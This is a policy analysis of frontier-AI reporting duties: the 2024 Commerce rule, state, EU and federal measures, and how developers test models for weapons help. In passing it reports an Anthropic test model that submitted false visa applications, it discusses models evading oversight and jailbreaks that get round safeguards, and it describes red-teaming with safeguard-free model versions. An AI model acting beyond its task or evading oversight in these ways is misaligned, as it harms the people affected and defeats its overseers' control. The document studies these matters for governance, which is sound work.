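The proposed rule imposed a reporting duty but gave BIS no power to delay a training run, block a release or order a company to add a safeguard. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply with that duty. A company that truthfully reported that its model could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon would have complied.

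BIS planned to use the information to decide whether the government should take other action, such as investing in defences against a capability a company had found. Bullock also saw value in the practice BIS would get. Most of the more ambitious proposals for regulating frontier AI depend on a government that can collect and understand safety information, and an agency that had read these reports for a few years would be better at both.

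The public would not have seen the reports. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing information collected in this way unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The ban protects trade secrets and the details of weapons tests, but it would also have prevented outside scientists from checking whether a company's tests supported its conclusions.

### Disagreement about timing

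BIS invited comments until 11 October 2024, and trade associations objected that quarterly reporting was too frequent. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. SIIA also wanted one or two reports a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted one. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for two a year and more time to answer questions.

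Safety organisations worried more about what might happen between reports. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, wanted companies to report within five days any major improvement in capabilities with imminent implications for national defence. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a one-week deadline for reporting "unforeseen system behaviors". These are dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from the company's reported plans.

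The two proposals are similar but would cover different cases. If a company sets out to build an excellent hacking model and succeeds, the one-week deadline might not apply, because the success was not unforeseen. Palisade's deadline would apply, because it depends on the danger rather than the company's expectations. But the company has to judge whether an improvement is "major" and its implications "imminent", and an optimistic company may decide that very few improvements qualify.

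MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggested special reports for significant unanticipated developments and a regular reporting schedule matched to the typical length of a large training run. Encode, an AI policy group, thought quarterly reports were generally adequate but that BIS might sometimes need the authority to request a report outside that schedule. That authority would help only after BIS had heard of a problem from someone else.

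The positions of industry and the safety groups were closer than they look. A rule could require a full report twice a year and a short alert within days of a dangerous discovery. This would mean less paperwork than BIS's proposal and give officials the most urgent information months earlier. The Chamber's request, which would have meant annual reports with no alerts, seems much worse, because a company that found a serious capability just after one report could wait a year to tell BIS.

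### Disagreement about what the reports should contain

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called the proposal valuable overall because it would let the government see companies' plans, red-team results and security measures. Other supporters doubted that a company's own summary of its tests would be enough.

Chaudhry asked for the raw data because companies usually report an average, which can hide the result that matters most. For example, testers might ask a model 100 times for help with a step in making a weapon. If it gives a complete, correct answer three times, its average score is 3%, but an attacker who can ask 100 times will probably get the answer. Testers may also discard the three successes as flukes, so Chaudhry wanted companies to include anomalous results and label them as such. Chaudhry asked companies that could not share the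 raw data to report at least the range and distribution of their results.

He also wanted BIS to know who had done the testing. A model may seem harmless because the people questioning it didn't know enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer. Companies would submit an anonymous profile of each tester, listing their field, years of experience and any financial ties to the developer.

Several organisations wanted BIS to hear from employees directly. Chaudhry argued that a company's researchers will probably be the first to find a dangerous capability and may fear for their jobs if they raise it internally. They may also disagree with the company's interpretation of a result. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel for both staff and third parties. Palisade wanted a protected or anonymous channel, and a statement from each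 company that its non-disclosure agreements would not stop anyone from using it.

Palisade's most ambitious idea was for BIS to interview employees every quarter, choosing them itself from a list of staff on different teams. BIS would then depend less on the company's write-up, and wouldn't have to rely on employees being brave enough to come forward. Palisade also wanted each company to forecast when it or its rivals would reach particular dangerous capabilities, and to include a short summary for officials without technical training. The forecasts would often have been wrong, but they could have given the government time to prepare defences, which it can't build in the week after a test result arrives.

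The January 2024 survey seems to have been more detailed than the four subjects suggest. SIIA's comments refer to questions about scores on general benchmarks, "pauses" in development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA objected that companies would often do better to ask whether they had the right safeguards than whether they should pause. It added that outside evaluators aren't usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release, and that the survey should not imply otherwise.

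### Burden and secrecy

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. The low end was zero because the training threshold was higher than the computation used for "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. BIS estimated that the work would take the companies a total of 5,000 hours a year.

The trade associations divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and replied that the result, about 333 hours each, was far too low. The Chamber said a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, do the red-teaming and forecast demand. An average of 333 hours is the lowest that BIS's figures allow, though the Chamber called it BIS's maximum for each company. If only five companies had to report, the same 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 each.

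The associations may well have been right that BIS underestimated the work, but it seems unlikely that the work would have been a serious burden. Even if each company needed ten times as long as BIS estimated, 3,333 hours is less than a year's work for two full-time employees, and BIS described the companies as "well-resourced technology companies". SIIA worried about start-ups, but few start-ups can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

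Some of the narrower complaints are stronger. The rule didn't make clear whether a company had to keep resubmitting details of a cluster it had already reported, and CCIA reasonably suggested that a short confirmation should be enough. SIIA also warned that BIS might collect so much information that it would overlook what was important. This is a problem for officials as much as for companies, and Chaudhry's request for raw data would have made it worse.

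The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warned that it may be impossible to establish who "owns" or "possesses" an open-source model built by volunteers in several countries. The group feared that the reporting duties would discourage people from contributing to such projects. But few informal projects use anywhere near 10^26 operations to train a model, and a large company that publishes its model's weights can still report who trained it.

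The industry groups also wanted stronger protection for what companies submitted. CCIA and the Chamber asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records. The Defense Production Act already restricted disclosure, so the more serious risk was probably theft. BIS had proposed to receive notifications by email and had not yet decided how companies would send their detailed answers. SIIA argued against using email for either. Even if a company encrypts an attachment and sends the password in a separate email, an intruder in the recipient's inbox will find both. SIIA suggested a secure portal with access controls, like one the government already used for reports on software security. This was good advice, because BIS would have been collecting descriptions of the most dangerous things several companies' models could do and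 of how each company guarded its weights.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The most basic objection was that the president should not have used the Defense Production Act to regulate AI. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Act is an emergency power, that AI is not an emergency, and that the rule would impose reporting duties on companies with no end date.

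BIS relied on section 705 of the act, which authorises the president to obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Its argument was therefore mostly about the defence industry. BIS said manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software, so the government needed to know which models were coming and whether they were reliable and secure enough for such products. Its last reason was the danger that adversaries or terrorists might misuse the models.

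Bullock agreed that this was a new use of the act. The government had mainly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including one by BIS on artificial intelligence in 1994. But he found nothing in the act to prevent a survey from continuing indefinitely. Congress had also widened the definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the act for civilian purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California in 2000 and 2001. He concluded that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal.

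This seems right about the text of section 705, and the companies best placed to sue showed little interest in suing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting in principle, but OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to limit what it used the information for.

Congress had not voted for AI reporting, so a new president could end the programme without congressional approval. Bullock expected reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them, and he thought an explicit law would be better.

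Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. CIO Dive reports that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. BIS had not issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. The revocation removed the president's instruction to use section 705 to collect these reports, but it did not repeal the section itself, which Congress enacted.

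When BIS proposed the rule, it confirmed that it had already collected information from developers through the January 2024 survey. It planned to excuse companies that had answered in full from reporting the same facts again. Because the answers are confidential, outsiders can't tell how many companies had red-team results to report in early 2024, or whether any of those results were alarming.

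## Reporting duties adopted or proposed since 2025

No federal law has replaced the reporting order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. As of December 2026, the main legal duties on frontier developers come from California and the European Union, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. The White House has asked companies for early access to new models and told them to report incidents. Members of Congress have introduced several reporting bills, but none has become law.

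Officials would learn what a model can do under some of these measures, but only that something has gone wrong under others. Suppose again that testers discover on 16 January that an unreleased model is very good at breaking into computer networks. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, officials might not have received the results until mid-May. Under the newer measures, they would receive them within a week, later, or not at all, depending on the measure.

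### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers can redact the risk frameworks and transparency reports they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must keep the unredacted information for five years but don't have to send it to the state, so state officials initially see only what the public sees.

Large developers do have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services one confidential document, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. It is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The state might therefore learn of the 16 January discovery by the spring, even if the company hadn't released the model. But a model that could teach a novice to make a weapon may pose little risk while only the company's staff can use it, so the summary might include little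 about that ability.

SB 53's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines apply only to incidents, which the law defines narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications to the State Department hurt nobody, so the law would probably not have required a report.

California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jackson Lewis' *Senate Bill 53* (2025). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Large developers must disclose in their transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. The law firm overstates this duty when it writes that the reports must contain independent third-party evaluations. The law also protects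 employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks and provides for anonymous reporting, which is part of what Chaudhry and Palisade Research had wanted from the Commerce Department.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers less time to report safety incidents. They must notify the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Its full-time staff may be better at questioning vague reports than an emergency-management agency would be, but the office is too new to tell.

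Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier AI safety bill in the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes that the federal bill is meant to override.

The Trump administration has opposed state rules of this kind. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

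The administration has also tried to weaken state laws that have already passed. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, the president directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, says the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He seems to be right, because an executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a court or Congress would have to set the state law aside. Developers therefore still have to comply with SB 53.

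### The European Union

The EU's rules call for the most detailed evidence of a model's capabilities of any measure in force. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the EU's compute threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

A company that signs the code of practice agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the EU market. The report includes the results of all tests relevant to the model's systemic risks, which include help with weapons and cyberattacks. It explains how testers ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human performance where a comparison makes sense. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the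 AI Office can ask for more.

This covers much of the checklist that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for published reports and supplies some of the raw data that Chaudhry wanted from American companies. But five samples can easily miss rare successes. If a model gives a complete answer to a dangerous question 3% of the time, five random samples have only a 14% chance of including one. With 100 samples the chance is 95%, so an official worried about rare successes should ask for more than five.

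The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, so the AI Office might not learn of the 16 January discovery while the company used the model only in-house. A company that hasn't signed the code doesn't have to submit a Model Report in this form, but it must show some other way that it complies with the act.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times what California can seek for one violation.

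The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

Article 73 of the AI Act, which news stories sometimes confuse with these duties, covers "high-risk" systems, such as some medical software. It requires reports to national authorities within two to 15 days, but only about harm that has already happened. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) gives the example of an AI system whose wrong analysis leads a doctor to harm a patient. Article 73 doesn't require reports on whether a system could help someone make a weapon. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027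 at the earliest.

### Voluntary access to new models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to let officials test new models for up to 30 days. According to MeriTalk, the testing takes place before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The order sets no penalty for refusing, so officials would learn of the 16 January discovery only if the company chose to take part.

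Keeping the review framework secret may reduce participation. On 4 August, officials met leading AI companies at the White House to explain how the reviews would work. The officials said the government would not publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

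It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but there seems to be less reason to withhold from a small developer who will handle its model, how long they will keep it and what happens if they find something alarming. A voluntary programme with unpublished terms will probably attract the companies that already work closely with the government, and officials already know more about those companies' models than about others.

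In late September, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. It endorses independent auditors, action on unintended behaviour by models, and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

### The October statement on incidents

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump set up around the same time, used stronger language in the statement it issued in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. According to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, the task force called reporting incidents and repairing the harm a critical national security duty that was not optional. It also expected companies to compensate those harmed and to cooperate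 fully with federal and state law enforcement.

The statement doesn't appear to have any legal force of its own, although headlines called it a mandate. Accounts of it cite no statute or regulation that creates the duty and give no deadline beyond "immediately". UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no explanation of how the government would check compliance. The force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to the White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting requirements by mid-November.

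The administration could probably issue a binding demand under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as the Commerce Department planned to do in 2024.

Companies still have reasons to comply. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is one of the force's leaders, and his agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under existing law. The FTC might investigate a company that hid a serious incident. But it would have to meet separate legal tests, and showing that the company missed the force's undefined deadline would not be enough.

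The task force began building a reporting system at the October meeting. It adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", in which users get round a model's safeguards. Officials could learn about a model's capabilities from a jailbreak report, because it may describe what the model did once its safeguards failed.

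The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, including during training. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the practices as voluntary. The force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover both biosecurity and cybersecurity, so the force's work may eventually extend to weapons capabilities.

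At the force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, but nobody announced a finished standard. Members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. This account comes from a Reuters report, carried by CNA, that was based on a statement from the administration.

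Press accounts disagree about who would get the legal protection. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed official, that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack.

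Geller's version fits the Reuters account better. His version would protect a bank that an AI agent had broken into, but it might do nothing for the agent's developer. Bloomberg's version would protect the developer and be a clear retreat from October's threats. Both versions could be true if the force discussed the two groups together. In either case, the force made a recommendation to agencies, and the reports don't show that any have adopted it.

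An existing law protects companies that share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in early December 2026. If it lapses, companies will have less legal protection just as the force is asking them to share more.

### Bills in Congress

One bill comes close to a general duty to report dangerous capabilities, despite its name. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), written by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about "reportable activity". This includes the theft of model weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight, but it also includes:

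- capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure
- capabilities that could do the same for CBRN or explosive weapons, by helping people who would otherwise lack the ability
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up or automate AI research
- near misses, in which serious harm was likely and only luck or an outsider's action prevented it

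For cyber and weapons capabilities, the help must be at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. A capability can be reportable even if nothing has gone wrong. If the model in the 16 January example were covered, the company would have to report by 23 January, almost four months earlier than under the 2024 proposal.

The bill also avoids a common loophole by exempting behaviour that testers deliberately provoke only when it is an attempt to escape oversight. If testers remove a model's safeguards and find that it gives expert advice on weapons, the company can't use that exemption. Nor does the bill excuse a capability just because the developer's safeguards hide it from users.

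The bill's weak point is that the seven-day reporting deadline starts when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Like the 2024 proposal, the bill doesn't require any tests, so a company that doesn't test may have nothing to report. The standard is also unclear when results are inconclusive. If a company can't rule out that its model helps novices, a cautious lawyer would probably say it reasonably believes that the model "could" help them, because the bill's wording is so broad. But another company with the same results could decide to wait.

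The report may also lack detail. Developers must describe the capability, when they discovered it and what it might mean for national security, but the bill doesn't expressly require them to include scores, test methods or the number of trials. The Commerce Department could and should require these by regulation.

The department would also have 180 days to set the thresholds that determine which developers and models the law covers. A general rule, such as "every model above a certain score", could cover a new model as soon as its developer had tested it. If the department had to name each model separately, a dangerous new one could go unreported until officials learned of it some other way.

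Moran's bill would protect companies that report. Courts and agencies couldn't use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use the information to prevent or reduce a danger, and anyone could sue using evidence obtained independently. Reports would be exempt from public records laws, but the department would have to tell congressional leaders about each one within 30 days, or within 48 hours if it described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

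This looks like a sensible trade for capability reports, because a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has often done nothing wrong and should want to tell someone. It looks less sensible for incident reports. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network because its developer was careless, a regulator who learned of it from the developer's report would have to build a case from other evidence.

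The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost a developer up to $20 million. The department could also issue subpoenas and inspect company records to find out whether a developer had withheld something.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create a broader disclosure system and give the government more powers, but officials would often learn about a new capability later. The bill grew out of a larger draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports.

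The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. A developer that redacts anything must send the unredacted version to the under secretary, which fixes a weakness in California's law. Large developers must also hire an outside auditor every year and send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The under secretary must agree to any change in that schedule, whereas in California a company can change it by notifying the state in writing.

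Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control of a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define "loss of control", so a company might argue that an agent that filled in the wrong web form had only malfunctioned.

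The discovery on 16 January would not start the 72-hour clock, which applies to incidents rather than capabilities. The under secretary might learn of it from the next quarterly summary or, for the biggest companies, from a licensed verifier. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these "independent verification organizations". The verifier would have access to unredacted records and staff. At least every six months, it would report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the report before the government saw it.

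To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it will use, and the under secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. This is the closest the bill comes to setting standards for capability tests. This approach allows methods to improve, but two verifiers could use different tests and produce results that are hard to compare.

A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, a power the 2024 proposal lacked. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, compared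 with $1 million for failing to report, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, existing large developers wouldn't have to publish their frameworks until 1 March 2028. The department would have until late August 2027 to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier. If the department used all its time, the biggest developers might not need a verifier until late August 2028 or later.

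The bill may also change considerably before then. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan had not released the full text at the end of November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

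The largest change is that the new version would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The new version is better for reporting because New York could keep its rules if Congress weakened the federal ones, but courts may struggle to decide which law is more protective. For example, New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, three times the FRONTIER Act's figure, but the federal fine grows every day.

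#### Review before release

The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, would make government testing mandatory. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

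The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A company could generally deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations. If the government failed to finish on time, the company could deploy the model anyway. This would protect developers from indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances seem necessary for some weapons tests, because the tester may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. But the review is tied to deployment, so officials might not learn about the 16 January discovery as long as the company did not release the model.

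#### Prospects in the new Congress

All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first. The FRONTIER Act was still pending in committee in the autumn, and the American AI Security Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Sponsors can reintroduce the bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Trump will still be president, so a reporting law will need either his signature or substantial Republican support to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

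There is some cross-party support. Moran, a Republican, is one of three co-chairs of the House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The law firm also describes a policy framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, that would require prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities as well as incidents. The firm's summary doesn't mention weapons capabilities. The hacks of 2026 have made cyber capabilities more pressing for many lawmakers, and a bill on those alone might pass more easily than Moran's. But the government would then still depend on state laws, foreign regulators and voluntary reports for information about biological weapons.

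The table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses the July text.

| Measure and status | Who reports to whom | Capability evidence | Deadline for incidents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Frontier developers to the public and California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk assessments from large developers, at release; internal-use summaries every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Up to $1 million per violation |
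| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers to the public and New York State | Published safety information, similar to California's | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office | Detailed test results and samples before the model goes on the market, for companies that sign the code | 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
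| Executive order of June 2026, in force | Volunteers to federal agencies | Access to the model for up to 30 days | None | None |
| Super Intelligence Force statement, October 2026 | AI developers to the federal government | None | "Immediately" | None stated |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, not enacted | Designated developers to the Commerce Department | Description of a dangerous capability within 7 days | 7 days, or sooner for imminent risks | Up to $2 million per violation per day |
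| FRONTIER Act, not enacted, being rewritten | Frontier developers and licensed verifiers to the Commerce Department; some reports also public | Assessment results at release; internal-use summaries every three months; verifiers' reports every six months | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| American AI Security Act, not enacted | Developers of covered models to the NSA | Access to the model and information about safety tests before release | Not the bill's subject | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

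## Question sets and expert red-teaming on weapons

Much of what developers report about weapons help comes from question sets and expert red-teaming. A question set is an exam that a developer can rerun on each new model with little effort, while expert red-teaming needs specialists to probe the model and grade its answers. Neither method has non-experts try to make anything, so someone has to judge what the results mean for them.

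### The Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), an exam published in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work, especially troubleshooting failed experiments. SecureBio explains in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the questions focus on methods that could be misused but leave out openly hazardous material. SecureBio's separate exam, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers the pathogens that worry experts most.

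Virologists with a PhD, or studying for one, wrote and reviewed the questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each question describes a laboratory scenario in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

This scoring understates everyone's knowledge. A question with six statements has 64 possible answers, so guessing almost never works. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right only about 26% of the time. At 90% per statement, the figure is 53%, so a modest advantage in knowledge can double the exam score.

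The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, and a score of 31% was enough for roughly the top fifth. SecureBio often gives experts only a subset of the questions so that they can stay within their specialities. A model has to answer every question, which makes outscoring the experts more impressive, but the subsets also make some comparisons with individual experts unreliable. On another SecureBio exam, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered just two questions.

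Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model SecureBio tested that outscored every expert on the VCT. GPT-5.5 became the second in April 2026, with 52.0%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model, OpenAI's next flagship, a score of about 54%. In September, SecureBio reported 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 58%.

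The differences among these models are too small to mean much. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the exam, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, so the two models swapped places. Developers may not use the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only questions without images and puts the full exam at 279 questions, not 322.

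Testers also score refusals differently. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its corrected scores, while OpenAI publishes a second score that counts them as correct. The choice can determine whether a model scores above OpenAI's warning level, which is 80% on a 60-question exam about practical knowledge. Astra's published scores on that exam match 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, which is 63% if refusals count as wrong, 86% if they are left out and 90% if they count as correct.

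### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, the level for giving novices meaningful help with known threats. It based this mainly on four exams, because it believes that learning laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for a novice. The first is the VCT. The second, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can fix errors planted in widely published laboratory procedures. The third, a 60-question exam that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, tests tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. For the fourth, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out procedures from their own laboratories, altered any that came from publications, and planted mistakes in them.

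| Exam | Questions | OpenAI's warning level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80%, the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

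With refusals counted as correct, Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four exams, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI added that studies of people working in a laboratory might change this decision. Whether it would have decided the same if Astra had exceeded the level on only two exams is a matter of judgement.

Oddly, the table shows that Astra did worse than good scientists on common published procedures, which it has probably read about many times, but better than good scientists on unpublished ones. The human comparison may partly explain this. A different group of people took each exam, and with only 12 in each group, the 80th percentile depends on how the best three or so happened to do. The four results don't form a single scale of laboratory skill.

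Developers also choose their own warning levels. Anthropic considers a VCT score notable once it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%. A score of 25% would therefore exceed Anthropic's warning level but not OpenAI's. This difference no longer affects the leading models, which score far above both levels, but it could affect a report from a smaller developer.

OpenAI used four tests of a different kind to decide that Astra was not Critical. In these tests, the model predicts the results of real experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, and its closest result was 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says they were hard to set. It consulted 14 outside experts for three of the tests. An official should therefore put less weight on "not Critical" than the precise scores might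 seem to justify, since nobody has shown that a score of 0.60 separates safe models from unsafe ones.

### How specialists probe and grade a model

Exams can't show whether a model is any use over a long project, so developers also ask specialists to try it. The specialists often work with a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has built without the usual safeguards. Anthropic had experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence develop catastrophic scenarios with the help of Mythos 5.1. Each expert then graded the model's uplift from 0 to 4:

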